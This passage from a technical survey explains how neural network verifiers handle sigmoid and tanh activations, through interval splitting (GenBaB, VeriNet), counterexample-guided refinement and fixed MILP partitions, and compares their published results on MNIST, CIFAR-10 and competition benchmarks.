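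The drawback is that later layers don't benefit fully from the split. Suppose the tanh neuron with interval [−2, 2] feeds a second tanh neuron, which receives three times the first one's output. The tightest possible interval for the second neuron is [−2.89, 2.89]. After a split at 0, that interval could shrink to [0, 2.89] in the half where z ≥ 0, and the average gap between the second neuron's bounding lines would fall from 0.62 to 0.40. GenBaB keeps the old interval and the wider gap until it also splits the second neuron.

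The developers of α,β-CROWN have since addressed this by adding a step called Clip-and-Verify to their 2025 competition entry. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the step removes parts of a subproblem that are already proved and tightens the intervals of intermediate layers during the search. The developers report that it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable. They give no separate figure for sigmoid or tanh networks.

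### VeriNet, an earlier splitting verifier

VeriNet, the verifier for which Henriksen and Lomuscio derived the least-area lines, split sigmoid and tanh intervals in 2020, before GenBaB. Its overall loop is similar to GenBaB's, but most of the steps differ.

To choose a neuron, VeriNet records how far each output could move if that neuron's activation followed its upper line instead of its lower one. It then adds up the movements that make the proof harder by lowering the correct class's score or raising a rival's. A drop in the correct class's score counts once for every rival not yet ruled out, because preventing it helps rule out each of them. VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest total.

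One rule splits the interval at the point where the activation is halfway between its values at the two ends. For tanh on [−2, 2], this point is 0, which is also the interval's midpoint and the cut that minimizes the area between the bounds. On [0, 4], the point is 0.55, and the average gap between the bounds is more than twice as large as with the least-area cut.

Unlike GenBaB, VeriNet recomputes the bounds of every layer after the split neuron. It passes the split constraints to a linear programming solver, which either rules out a violation or returns a possible counterexample. If the counterexample is spurious, VeriNet uses it as the starting point of a gradient-based search for a real one nearby.

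Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it proves or disproves every property given enough time. For sigmoid and tanh, which remain nonlinear after any split, they prove only that it is sound.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons and a one-hour time limit. VeriNet proved significantly more cases than DeepPoly, a method that propagates bounds without splitting. They think the better lines are the most likely reason, so the result shows little about how much the splitting contributed.

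### Results on MNIST

Shi and colleagues measured that contribution by running α,β-CROWN with and without GenBaB. The table shows how many of the first 100 MNIST test images each method verified. A network labelled 6×100 has six layers of 100 hidden neurons, and ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more.

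| Network | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh ConvSmall | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Splitting helped on six of the eight networks, but the gains were modest. It raised the number of verified images from 289 to 308 out of a possible 381 on the four sigmoid networks, and from 264 to 277 out of a possible 385 on the four tanh networks. Some of the remaining images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, but the verifier left most of the difficult cases undecided.

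The VeriNet column shows how much the underlying bounds matter. On the three tanh networks where both ran, VeriNet with splitting verified fewer than half as many images as α,β-CROWN did without splitting. Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet themselves and could not get a licence for the solver it needs on larger networks, so the column has two gaps. Their baselines also include a method built on the verifier Marabou, which refines a piecewise-linear model as it runs.

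### Where the starting bounds were too loose

GenBaB verified no additional images on the sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100 networks. Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds before splitting were typically too loose for splitting to verify the remaining images. They suggest this may be because the networks were trained without regard to robustness.

A looser starting bound can greatly increase the number of subproblems. If each split raised the lower bound on h by 0.1 in both halves, a starting bound of −0.5 would lead to about 32 subproblems at the bottom of the search tree, and a starting bound of −2 would lead to about a million.

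Several groups have worked on the starting bounds instead. CROWN, the bound-propagation method underlying α,β-CROWN, finds its tangent points by binary search. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a search whose starting point and step multiplier an automatic tuning tool chooses for each property. This raised the lower bound on the network's output by 25% on average, without any splitting.

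Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, made the slope of each tangent directly adjustable. An upper tangent to the sigmoid with slope α touches it at

x = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and its intercept is σ(x) − αx. Gradient ascent can therefore change the slope while the formula keeps the line on the curve. The line remains a sound bound as long as α stays within a range that the method computes beforehand from the neuron's interval.

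*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports lines that, even before any tuning, verify more properties than those of α-CROWN, the slope-tuning part of α,β-CROWN. The tests included sigmoid and tanh networks with six layers of 500 neurons. Better starting lines can be combined with splitting, since GenBaB can work with any method of drawing the lines.

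### Results on CIFAR-10

Splitting made a much larger difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Shi and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks to resist attacks, allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range, and set a time limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed every image that plain bound propagation could verify and every image with a known counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The counts cover only fairly hard cases, so they are not comparable with those for MNIST.

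The table also compares versions of GenBaB with different parts included. "Basic splitting" chooses neurons with a generalised version of BaBSR and always cuts each interval in the middle. The version in the next column replaces BaBSR with the shortcut estimate, and the version in the last column also uses GenBaB's table of cut points.

| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With shortcut estimate | Full GenBaB |
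|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Full GenBaB verified 98 more images than α,β-CROWN without splitting. Basic splitting accounts for 23 of these, better choice of neurons for 71, and the cut-point table for only four. For sigmoid and tanh, choosing which neuron to split therefore matters far more than choosing where to split it. The table helped more with GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, raising the number verified on a 4×100 network from 74 to 82.

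The table adds little, even though a better cut nearly halved the average gap in the [0, 4] example. One likely reason is that many intervals are shorter or more symmetric than [0, 4], which puts the best cut close to the middle. The table also minimises area, which does not always give the best bound on h.

Splitting helps less on larger networks. On the four-layer sigmoid networks, it verified 30 more images with 100 neurons per layer but only eight more with 500. On the six-layer tanh network, GenBaB still left 90 of the 100 images undecided. Splitting still helped when the researchers allowed larger changes to the pixels. At 8/255, GenBaB increased the number of verified images from 16 to 37 on the sigmoid 4×100 network and from 11 to 19 on the tanh version.

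Shi and colleagues also tested LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs together. Splitting raised the count from 82 to 84 on an MNIST model, and from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 on two CIFAR-10 models.

### Competition results since then

The annual competition gives more recent figures, but only for networks that mix the sigmoid with other functions. In Ladner and colleagues' overview of the 2026 benchmarks, the sigmoid always appears alongside ReLUs, and tanh does not appear.

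One of the entrants, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation with tuned lines, and stops if that fails. The table compares how many properties SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN settled on three benchmarks that include sigmoids.

| Benchmark | Properties | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dist-shift (image classifier with realistic distortions) | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| ml4acopf (power-grid control) | 69 | 17 | 68 |
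| nn4sys (database and video-streaming software) | 194 | 26 | 194 |

Splitting sigmoids does not explain all of the difference. α,β-CROWN can also split ReLUs, add constraints and use a MILP solver, and it ran on a GPU while SuperSimple did not. Five other tools settled every dist-shift property, so that benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers.

An earlier test on the power-grid benchmark better isolates the effect of splitting. Of the 23 properties in the 2023 version, one has a counterexample. Shi and colleagues verified 16 of the other 22 without splitting, 21 by splitting only ReLUs, and all 22 by splitting the other functions too. Most of the gain came from splitting ReLUs. The 2026 competition has no results for networks built entirely from sigmoid or tanh neurons to compare with the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures.

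## Methods that refine a piecewise-linear model as they go

A verifier can also build its piecewise-linear model in stages, adding detail only where a failed proof shows that the model needs it. Methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. Build a coarse model, usually with one line above and one line below each activation.
2. Ask a solver for a point in the model that violates the property. If no such point exists, the property holds.
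3. Compare the point with the true activations. If they agree, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
4. If they disagree, the counterexample is spurious. Add a tighter bound that excludes it and return to step 2.

Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. "Abstraction" is their word for an over-approximation.

### Two refinements for one tanh neuron

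The earlier property h(z) = 0.8z − tanh(z) + 0.1 > 0 on [0, 2] illustrates the loop. The coarse model bounds tanh from above with the line 0.482z + 0.283. After each failed proof, we add the tangent to tanh at the point the solver returned as another upper bound.

| Solve | Upper lines in the model | Lowest h in the model | Where | True h there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.482z + 0.283 | −0.183 | z = 0 | 0.100 |
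| 2 | and the tangent at 0 | −0.009 | z = 0.545 | 0.039 |
| 3 | and the tangent at 0.545 | 0.030 | z = 0.350 | 0.044 |
| 4 | and the tangent at 0.350 | 0.035 | z = 0.451 | 0.038 |

The third solve proves the property. It would also narrowly prove the harder version with 0.07 in place of 0.1, for which repeated halving needed four cuts. But this case is favourable because tanh is concave on [0, 2] and only its upper bound matters, so every refinement is a single straight line and the model needs no integer variables.

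The fourth solve is unnecessary for the proof, but it would help someone who wanted to find the minimum itself. Each solve gives a lower bound on the minimum, and evaluating the true function at the solver's point gives an upper bound, so the loop can stop once the two are close enough. Here, four solves place the minimum between 0.035 and 0.038. Four tangents at evenly spaced points (0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2) give a lower bound of only 0.016, an error about seven times as large. The loop does better because it puts its tangents near the minimum, whose location is not known when an evenly spaced partition is chosen.

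### Restarting the solver or refining within one search

The simplest way to run the loop is to restart the solver after each refinement. This works with an existing solver without modifying it, but it repeats work. Any subproblem that the solver ruled out in one round is still impossible in the next, because the new model is tighter, yet the restarted solver has to rule it out again.

How much the earlier rounds add to the total time depends on how quickly the rounds lengthen. If each round takes twice as long as the one before, the total is less than twice the time of the last round. If ten rounds take equally long, it is ten times the time of the last round.

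The alternative is to refine inside a single search, as GenBaB does. Spatial branch-and-bound does much the same for general nonlinear optimisation problems. The solver keeps its earlier results, and each branch can have its own level of detail. A neuron might have ten short pieces in a difficult branch and one pair of lines everywhere else. In a restarted solver, a new bound applies to the whole problem. One refinement can therefore help many branches, but it also adds unneeded constraints to the easy ones.

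### Pulina and Tacchella's early verifier

Refinement is one of the oldest ideas in this field. Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced a network's smooth activations with Boolean combinations of linear constraints, which require the output to satisfy certain linear limits when the input lies in a certain range. They proved that this gives an over-approximation. They called a network safe if its output always stayed between two given values.

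*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a commentary on Pulina and Tacchella's paper, describes the refinement loop. The solver HySAT searched the model for an unsafe output. If the real network did not produce that output, the method refined the model and tried again. Pulina and Tacchella called this counterexample-*triggered* refinement, because a spurious counterexample showed that the model needed more detail but did not affect where the detail was added. A single parameter determined how much to refine, so the method could not concentrate on the neurons responsible for the failure.

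They tested it on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. They also added spurious counterexamples to the training data, reasoning that weak spots in the model might correspond to weak spots in the network. The retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) calls Pulina and Tacchella's paper the first on automated verification of shallow networks. Pulina and Tacchella, two of the survey's four authors, acknowledge that their early work handled only networks with tens of activation functions and that its encoding hardly scaled to later deep networks.

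### Turning a spurious counterexample into a bound

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used the counterexample to choose where to refine. They wanted to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when an image changes in a realistic way, such as becoming foggy. No simple formula describes fog, so they trained a second network, a generator, to produce the altered images. The generator takes the original image and a short list of numbers, and the verifier must cover every list whose magnitude is at most δ. A larger δ allows larger changes.

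The generators end in a layer of sigmoids, one for each output value, so there are 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. All the other activations are ReLUs. Wu and colleagues start by bounding each sigmoid with one line above and one below, then pass the model to Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks.

Suppose Marabou returns a counterexample in which a neuron has input p and output q, but the activation's true value at p is f(p). The method adds a bound with two segments that meet on the curve at p:

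b(z) = f(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p, and b(z) = f(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p.

The new constraint is y ≤ b(z) if q is above the curve and y ≥ b(z) if q is below it, so the output at p can no longer be q. The slopes β and γ must keep the bound on the correct side of the curve over the whole pre-activation interval. Wu and colleagues give formulas for these slopes that depend on where p lies relative to the inflection point.

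For a tanh neuron on the interval [−2, 2], the lower line 0.582z − 0.199 allows an output of 0.383 at z = 1, where tanh(1) is 0.762. A two-piece lower bound through (1, 0.762) excludes that output. To the right of z = 1, tanh is concave, so the bound can follow the secant from z = 1 to z = 2, which has a slope of 0.202. To the left, the line must stay below the curve all the way to z = −2, and the smallest slope that works is 0.816. Finding that slope takes a search, so Wu and colleagues use a formula that gives a valid but steeper line.

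The new bound is much tighter at z = 1 but looser at z = −2, where it allows values as low as −1.69, compared with −1.36 for the old line. The model therefore keeps both.

This refinement also makes the problem harder to solve. The new lower bound bends downwards at z = 1, so the region above it is not convex, and the solver must treat the two sides as separate cases, much as it does for an unstable ReLU. A single straight line is enough if the tangent at p stays on the correct side of the curve over the whole interval. It always does when the curve is concave on the interval and the counterexample lies above the curve, as in the first example, or when the curve is convex and the counterexample lies below it.

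### How many bounds to add

One new bound is enough to exclude a spurious counterexample, but such a counterexample usually violates many sigmoid constraints at once. If the method corrects only one of them, the solver may find another spurious counterexample nearby. Correcting hundreds could make the next round too slow. Wu and colleagues add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round.

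They chose these settings after trying several combinations on ten MNIST problems and ten CIFAR-10 problems. When the limit grew by half each round, starting limits of 10, 30 and 50 solved 10, 8 and 7 of the MNIST problems. When the limit doubled each round, the same starting limits solved 10, 10 and 9. On CIFAR-10, starting limits of 30 and 50 with doubling solved all ten problems, and every other combination solved nine. The best settings therefore vary between benchmarks, and 20 problems are too few to conclude much more.

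The published algorithm goes through the sigmoids in turn, without ranking them by how much a new bound would help. GenBaB gained most from choosing neurons well, so a ranking might help here too.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove that the loop reports a property as proved only if it holds for the real network, because every model in the loop is an over-approximation. They also prove that each refinement produces another over-approximation and excludes the spurious counterexample that prompted it.

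Neither result guarantees that the loop will finish. A model can contain infinitely many spurious counterexamples, so excluding one per round may never eliminate them all.

### Results on generated images

For each of 100 test images, Wu and colleagues raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer settle the property within 20 minutes. The table shows the average largest δ for which each method proved the property on MNIST, where the generator shears the digit sideways. "Lines only" uses one pair of lines per sigmoid and no search. "Lines and search" uses the same lines in Marabou, which can split the ReLUs but not improve the sigmoid bounds. In the next two columns, every sigmoid has an upper and a lower bound with two or three evenly spaced segments from the start.

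| Hidden neurons (generator; classifier) | Lines only | Lines and search | Fixed, 2 segments | Fixed, 3 segments | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200; 32 + 32 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| 400; 32 + 32 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 200; 64 + 32 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.150 |
| 400; 64 + 32 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| 200; 128 + 64 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
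| 400; 128 + 64 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.122 |

Refinement beat "lines and search" on all six pairs of networks, by 5% to 13%. On the four CIFAR-10 pairs, where the generator adds fog, the gains were about 5% to 12%. These gains are small, averaging less than one 0.02 step per image, and most of the progress beyond "lines only" on MNIST came from splitting ReLUs.

With refinement, the average runtime on MNIST also rose, from 8–76 seconds to 84–192 seconds, measured at the largest δ each method could prove. Part of the increase arose because refinement was proving larger values of δ, which is harder.

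The fixed partitions did surprisingly badly. With two segments per bound, the verifier proved a smaller average δ on five of the six pairs than it did with plain lines and search. Going from two segments to three helped on only one pair. A finer model can never make a true property false, so the solver probably ran out of time. With two bounds for each of 784 sigmoids, the fixed approach has 1,568 piecewise-linear bounds before the search begins. Refinement took 0.6 to 1.5 rounds on average, and two full rounds add at most 90 bounds.

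Wu and colleagues' average times do not support their statement that the fixed version performed much worse in runtime. With two segments, the fixed version was faster than refinement on five of the six pairs, though by only 0.3 seconds on one of them. These averages are for the largest δ that each version proved, so the fixed version was solving easier problems, and the values of δ are better evidence than the times.

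Even so, this experiment is a weak test of fixed partitions in general. Evenly spaced breakpoints fit a sigmoid poorly, and using only two or three segments does little to compensate. Sidrane and colleagues place OVERT's breakpoints much more carefully. The experiment also used Marabou, and a MILP solver with a good encoding might handle so many segments better. Still, the experiment shows that adding detail to every neuron can make a verifier prove less.

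Robustness to some kinds of change remained difficult to prove even with refinement. On one MNIST classifier, the method proved 96 of 100 images robust to brightness changes at δ = 0.2, but only four robust to shearing.

### Results on standard sigmoid networks

Wu and colleagues also added refinement to PRIMA, a method that bounds groups of neurons together without refining its model. They used four MNIST sigmoid networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Shi and colleagues later tested GenBaB on the same networks, and the last two columns repeat the figures they reported.

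| Network | PRIMA | PRIMA with refinement | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 92 | 97 |

On three of the networks, PRIMA with refinement verified 7 to 13 more images than PRIMA alone, and GenBaB verified even more. GenBaB and PRIMA also start from different bounds, so GenBaB's lead is not enough to conclude that splitting inside one search is better than restarting. On ConvSmall, α,β-CROWN verified 84 images without splitting, while PRIMA with refinement verified 63.

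Another test used 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN had solved 29, VeriNet 20, and ERAN, the tool that contains PRIMA, 19. Wu and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN first, then PRIMA with refinement on the remaining problems, and solved one more. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had not used its full five minutes on any of these problems, which suggests that it stopped because it could not improve its sigmoid bounds. With GenBaB, α,β-CROWN can now continue past that point.

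### The disputed 96

Shi and colleagues point out that the 96 images verified for the 9×100 network outnumber the 92 for which their attack found no counterexample. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, whereas a proof depends on the verifier's code. Both groups report using PRIMA's benchmark with the same limit on pixel changes (0.015). If they also used the same networks and images, at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong.

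The size of the gain is another warning sign, because refinement added 39 images on this network and at most 13 on any of the others. The other three results are below their upper limits, but some of the proofs behind them could still be wrong. The soundness theorems do not rule out incorrect proofs, because they apply to the algorithm, and its implementation can still contain errors.

To support their objection, Shi and colleagues cite a test designed to catch such errors. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples hidden in them. They trained each network to give the wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at nearby points that an attack was likely to try. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average counterexample was less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. They kept only the counterexamples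 that strong attacks missed. A verifier that claims to have proved a property with a known counterexample must contain a bug. Several of GenBaB's developers helped create the benchmark.

One of the tanh networks had ten properties with hidden counterexamples, and the 2023 version of Marabou claimed to have proved all ten. The 2024 version proved none. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it interacted with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown. Neither version made a false claim on the two sigmoid networks. The false proofs on the tanh network do not explain the 96, which came from an earlier program on a sigmoid network.

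Like Marabou, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had errors. Both made false claims on networks with average-pooling layers because a software package they share handled some of those layers incorrectly. The package's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench whose networks, according to Ladner and colleagues, use only ReLU activations. This version therefore cannot reveal errors in how a verifier bounds or refines sigmoid and tanh.

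## Size, error and runtime of the two approaches compared

A MILP solver with a fixed partition also splits pre-activation intervals, but only at the preset breakpoints. In the incremental encoding, branching on bᵢ gives one subproblem with z ≥ zᵢ and another with z ≤ zᵢ, the same constraints that GenBaB adds when it splits an interval at p = zᵢ. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar connection for ReLU networks. It starts from the MILP formulation and derives a family of branch-and-bound algorithms that includes earlier verifiers as special cases.

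### What still differs

Once the MILP solver has confined a neuron to one segment, it cannot branch further on that neuron, so the thickness of the band on that segment limits how far the error can be reduced. GenBaB can split the same part of the curve again, at any point along it.

The two approaches also calculate the bounds in each subproblem differently. The MILP solver solves a linear program that covers all the neurons at once and finds the best combination of their constraints. Bound propagation uses one line above and one line below each activation, which usually gives a weaker bound for the same band but takes far less computation. GenBaB recovers some of the lost tightness by drawing new lines after each split and tuning their slopes. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that verifiers that depend on a commercial LP solver, such as VeriNet, are less effective than those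 based on bound propagation.

Hardware widens the gap in speed. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once, and GenBaB adjusts the batch size to fit the GPU's memory. OVERT solves its MILPs with Gurobi, which runs its tree search on CPU cores.

### How error grows through the layers

Suppose the band around each activation allows outputs at most δ from the true output for any input. If the bounds are Warwicker and Rebennack's approximations shifted up and down, δ is 2ε. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how such errors accumulate.

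Compare the real network with any behaviour that the model allows for the same input. If the outputs of one layer differ by at most E, the inputs to the next layer differ by at most wE, where w is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. The activation multiplies this difference by at most its steepest slope s, and its own band adds up to δ:

new E ≤ s · w · (old E) + δ.

The slope limit s is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. An example network has three hidden layers, w = 4 between layers, and output weights whose absolute values sum to 2. The first layer receives exact inputs, so its error is δ.

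| Activation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Error in h | With 10 breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | δ | 2δ | 3δ | 6δ | 0.043 |
| Tanh | δ | 5δ | 21δ | 42δ | 0.63 |

This comparison puts tanh at a slight disadvantage, because the same weights make a steeper network with tanh than with sigmoid. Rewriting a tanh network with sigmoids multiplies the weights between hidden layers by four, which cancels the difference in slope.

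The limits are also pessimistic. Schwartz and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to applying the steepest slope across a neuron's whole interval, even where the curve is flatter. The calculation also ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights.

Let m be the smallest true value of h, and let A be the factor in the table, 6 or 42. The smallest value in the model lies between m − Aδ and m. If m is greater than Aδ, the model is fine enough to prove the property, given enough solving time. If m is smaller, the model may contain points where h ≤ 0, in which case more solving time won't produce a proof.

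Adaptive splitting has no such floor, but a small margin can still make it impractically slow. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a "robust" variant of verification is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other smooth activations. It covers only this variant because exact verification is even harder. Unless P = NP, neither approach can be fast on every network.

### From the margin to the number of binaries

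The error limit gives a rough size for the fixed model. A guaranteed proof needs 2Aε < m, and the optimal error falls as c/n² with n segments, where c is about 0.32 for the sigmoid and 0.67 for tanh over the tabulated ranges. The number of segments per neuron is therefore about

n ≈ √(2cA/m).

For the example network with 100 neurons in each of its three layers, this gives:

| Activation | Margin m | Largest ε | Segments per neuron | Binaries, one per segment | Binaries, logarithmic |
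|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.0042 | 9 | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | 0.00042 | 28 | 8,400 | 1,500 |
| Tanh | 0.05 | 0.00060 | 34 | 10,200 | 1,800 |
| Tanh | 0.005 | 0.000060 | 107 | 32,100 | 2,100 |

Because the error limit is pessimistic, a coarser model will often succeed, but nobody can tell how much coarser without trying it.

The calculation also gives every neuron the same number of segments, which is wasteful. In the tanh network, an error in the first layer can grow 32-fold before it reaches h, while an error in the third can only double. Schwartz and colleagues use these sensitivities to divide a fixed budget of segments among the neurons. They work out the smallest possible error for each neuron with one segment, two segments and so on. They then treat the allocation as a knapsack problem, choosing the number of segments for each neuron to minimise the total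 error, weighted by sensitivity.

When a layer's error falls as 1/n², where n is its number of segments, the ideal n is proportional to the cube root of the layer's sensitivity. The tanh network's layers have sensitivities of 32, 8 and 2, so the ideal ratio of segments is about 2.5 to 1.6 to 1. This allocation lowers the error limit by 30% compared with dividing the same number of segments equally.

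Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every unit learns its own activation function. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, it gave consistently narrower output ranges than an even allocation, in roughly the same total time. The method gives a fixed model some of the selectivity of adaptive splitting, but it has to rank the neurons by worst-case sensitivity before anyone knows which ones will prevent a proof.

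### How many subproblems splitting can create

Adaptive splitting can produce 2ᵏ subproblems after k levels of cuts. If every branch has to cut q neurons into four pieces each, the result is 4^q subproblems, or about a thousand for five neurons, a million for ten and a trillion for twenty. A verifier that bounded 10,000 subproblems a second would process three million in five minutes, which is enough for about 20 levels of cuts, or ten neurons.

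The number of cuts needed therefore depends on how the error is spread across the network. Suppose the starting bound on h is 0.1 too low, and 300 neurons each contribute 0.001 to the error. Even if a single cut removed all of a neuron's error, every branch would need 100 cuts. If ten neurons contributed 0.02 each instead, five such cuts per branch would be enough.

The error is more likely to be concentrated in a few neurons when the input region is small, because most pre-activation intervals are then short and the activation curve is nearly straight over them. Adaptive splitting can leave those neurons unsplit, whereas an even fixed partition gives every neuron the same number of segments. Larger regions and larger weights spread the error over more neurons.

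A fixed model does not avoid that problem, because the solver's first relaxation may be as loose as the starting bound in adaptive splitting. Tighter starting bounds, or a network trained to be easier to verify, would help both approaches more than extra segments or cuts.

### One problem solved both ways

A network with two tanh neurons is small enough to work through completely. The property is

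tanh(2x) − tanh(x) < 0.35 for every x in [−2, 2].

With t = tanh(x), the left side is t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²). Its largest value is about 0.300, at x = 0.531, so the margin is 0.05.

The fixed partition can use Warwicker and Rebennack's tabulated approximations for tanh on [−4, 4], which cover both neurons' pre-activation intervals, [−4, 4] and [−2, 2]. The proof needs an upper bound on tanh(2x) and a lower bound on tanh(x), each of which can be off by 2ε, for a total of 4ε. With eight breakpoints, ε is 0.0121 and the model's maximum can be no higher than 0.300 + 0.048 ≈ 0.349, which is just low enough for a guarantee. With six, ε is 0.0228 and the limit is 0.391, so there is no guarantee.

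The guarantee could be too cautious, but the approximations are simple enough to check directly. With all peak errors made equal, the six-breakpoint approximation has five pieces and bends at about ±0.70 and ±1.50. The resulting model reaches 0.359 at x = 0.35, where the true value is 0.268. Six breakpoints therefore fail, and more solving time would not help. Schwartz and colleagues describe sigmoid and tanh as well approximated with up to five pieces, but five pieces are too few even for this small problem.

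The eight-breakpoint approximation bends at about ±0.55, ±1.07 and ±1.78. Its model has a maximum of 0.328, below 0.35. Each neuron has seven segments, so the two neurons need 14 binary variables with one per segment, or six with a logarithmic encoding. Only 13 of the 49 combinations of segments can occur, because both neurons read the same x. Before branching, the relaxation allows a value of about 0.71, which is above 0.35, so the solver still has to search.

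In this example, adaptive splitting halves the range of x whenever the bound is 0.35 or more, which also halves both neurons' intervals. On each part, Henriksen and Lomuscio's least-area rule gives one line above tanh(2x) and one below tanh(x), and the bound is the largest difference between the two lines.

| Range of x | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.860 | cut at 0 |
| [−2, 0] | 0.342 | proved |
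| [0, 2] | 0.823 | cut at 1 |
| [0, 1] | 0.420 | cut at 0.5 |
| [1, 2] | 0.224 | proved |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.393 | cut at 0.25 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.353 | cut at 0.75 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.235 | proved |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.322 | proved |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.316 | proved |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.278 | proved |

Five cuts leave six proved pieces, and the proof takes 11 bound calculations with two lines each. An even partition into pieces the size of the smallest one would have 16 pieces. GenBaB would probably need more cuts because it updates only the interval of the neuron it splits, so it would have to cut the other neuron separately.

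Bound calculations and binaries are different units, so it is more useful to compare how each count changes with the margin. Lowering the limit from 0.35 to 0.31 would make the margin about five times smaller. To guarantee a result, the fixed model would need 18 breakpoints, or 17 segments per neuron instead of seven. The same splitting rule would end with nine pieces instead of six, after 17 bound calculations, because three of the original pieces would each need one more cut. With a limit of 0.9, it would need no cuts.

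This example favours splitting because it has only one input, so a split made for one neuron also narrows the other's range. With many inputs, neurons can vary more independently, so splitting produces many more pieces.

### What the published runtimes show

No published test seems to compare a MILP that uses fixed sigmoid or tanh bounds with GPU-based interval splitting on the same networks. Three experiments come close, but each differs from this comparison in an important way.

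In the experiment closest to a direct comparison, by Wu and colleagues, counterexample-guided refinement proved robustness to larger image changes than fixed, evenly spaced segments did. But the experiment did not test a MILP solver with well-placed breakpoints or the splitting of sigmoid intervals inside a single search.

An older experiment does use a MILP solver on sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (2018) presents a verifier that replaces each sigmoid with a differential equation. The function g(t) = σ(tx) starts at ½ when t = 0, reaches σ(x) when t = 1, and satisfies

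dg/dt = x g (1 − g).

A tool called Flow\* then encloses all the solutions, one layer at a time. For comparison, the researchers built a MILP with about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid, a number they chose to make the two methods' errors similar. They trained controllers with two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons to drive a simulated car up a hill, and computed the range of each controller's output.

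The MILP was faster on small networks and on wide networks with few layers. Its runtime grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Flow\*'s grew linearly. The MILP's runtime was also erratic, with one nine-layer network taking much less time than the eight-layer network of the same width. The researchers suspected that Gurobi had exploited a special case and warned against relying on such fast results.

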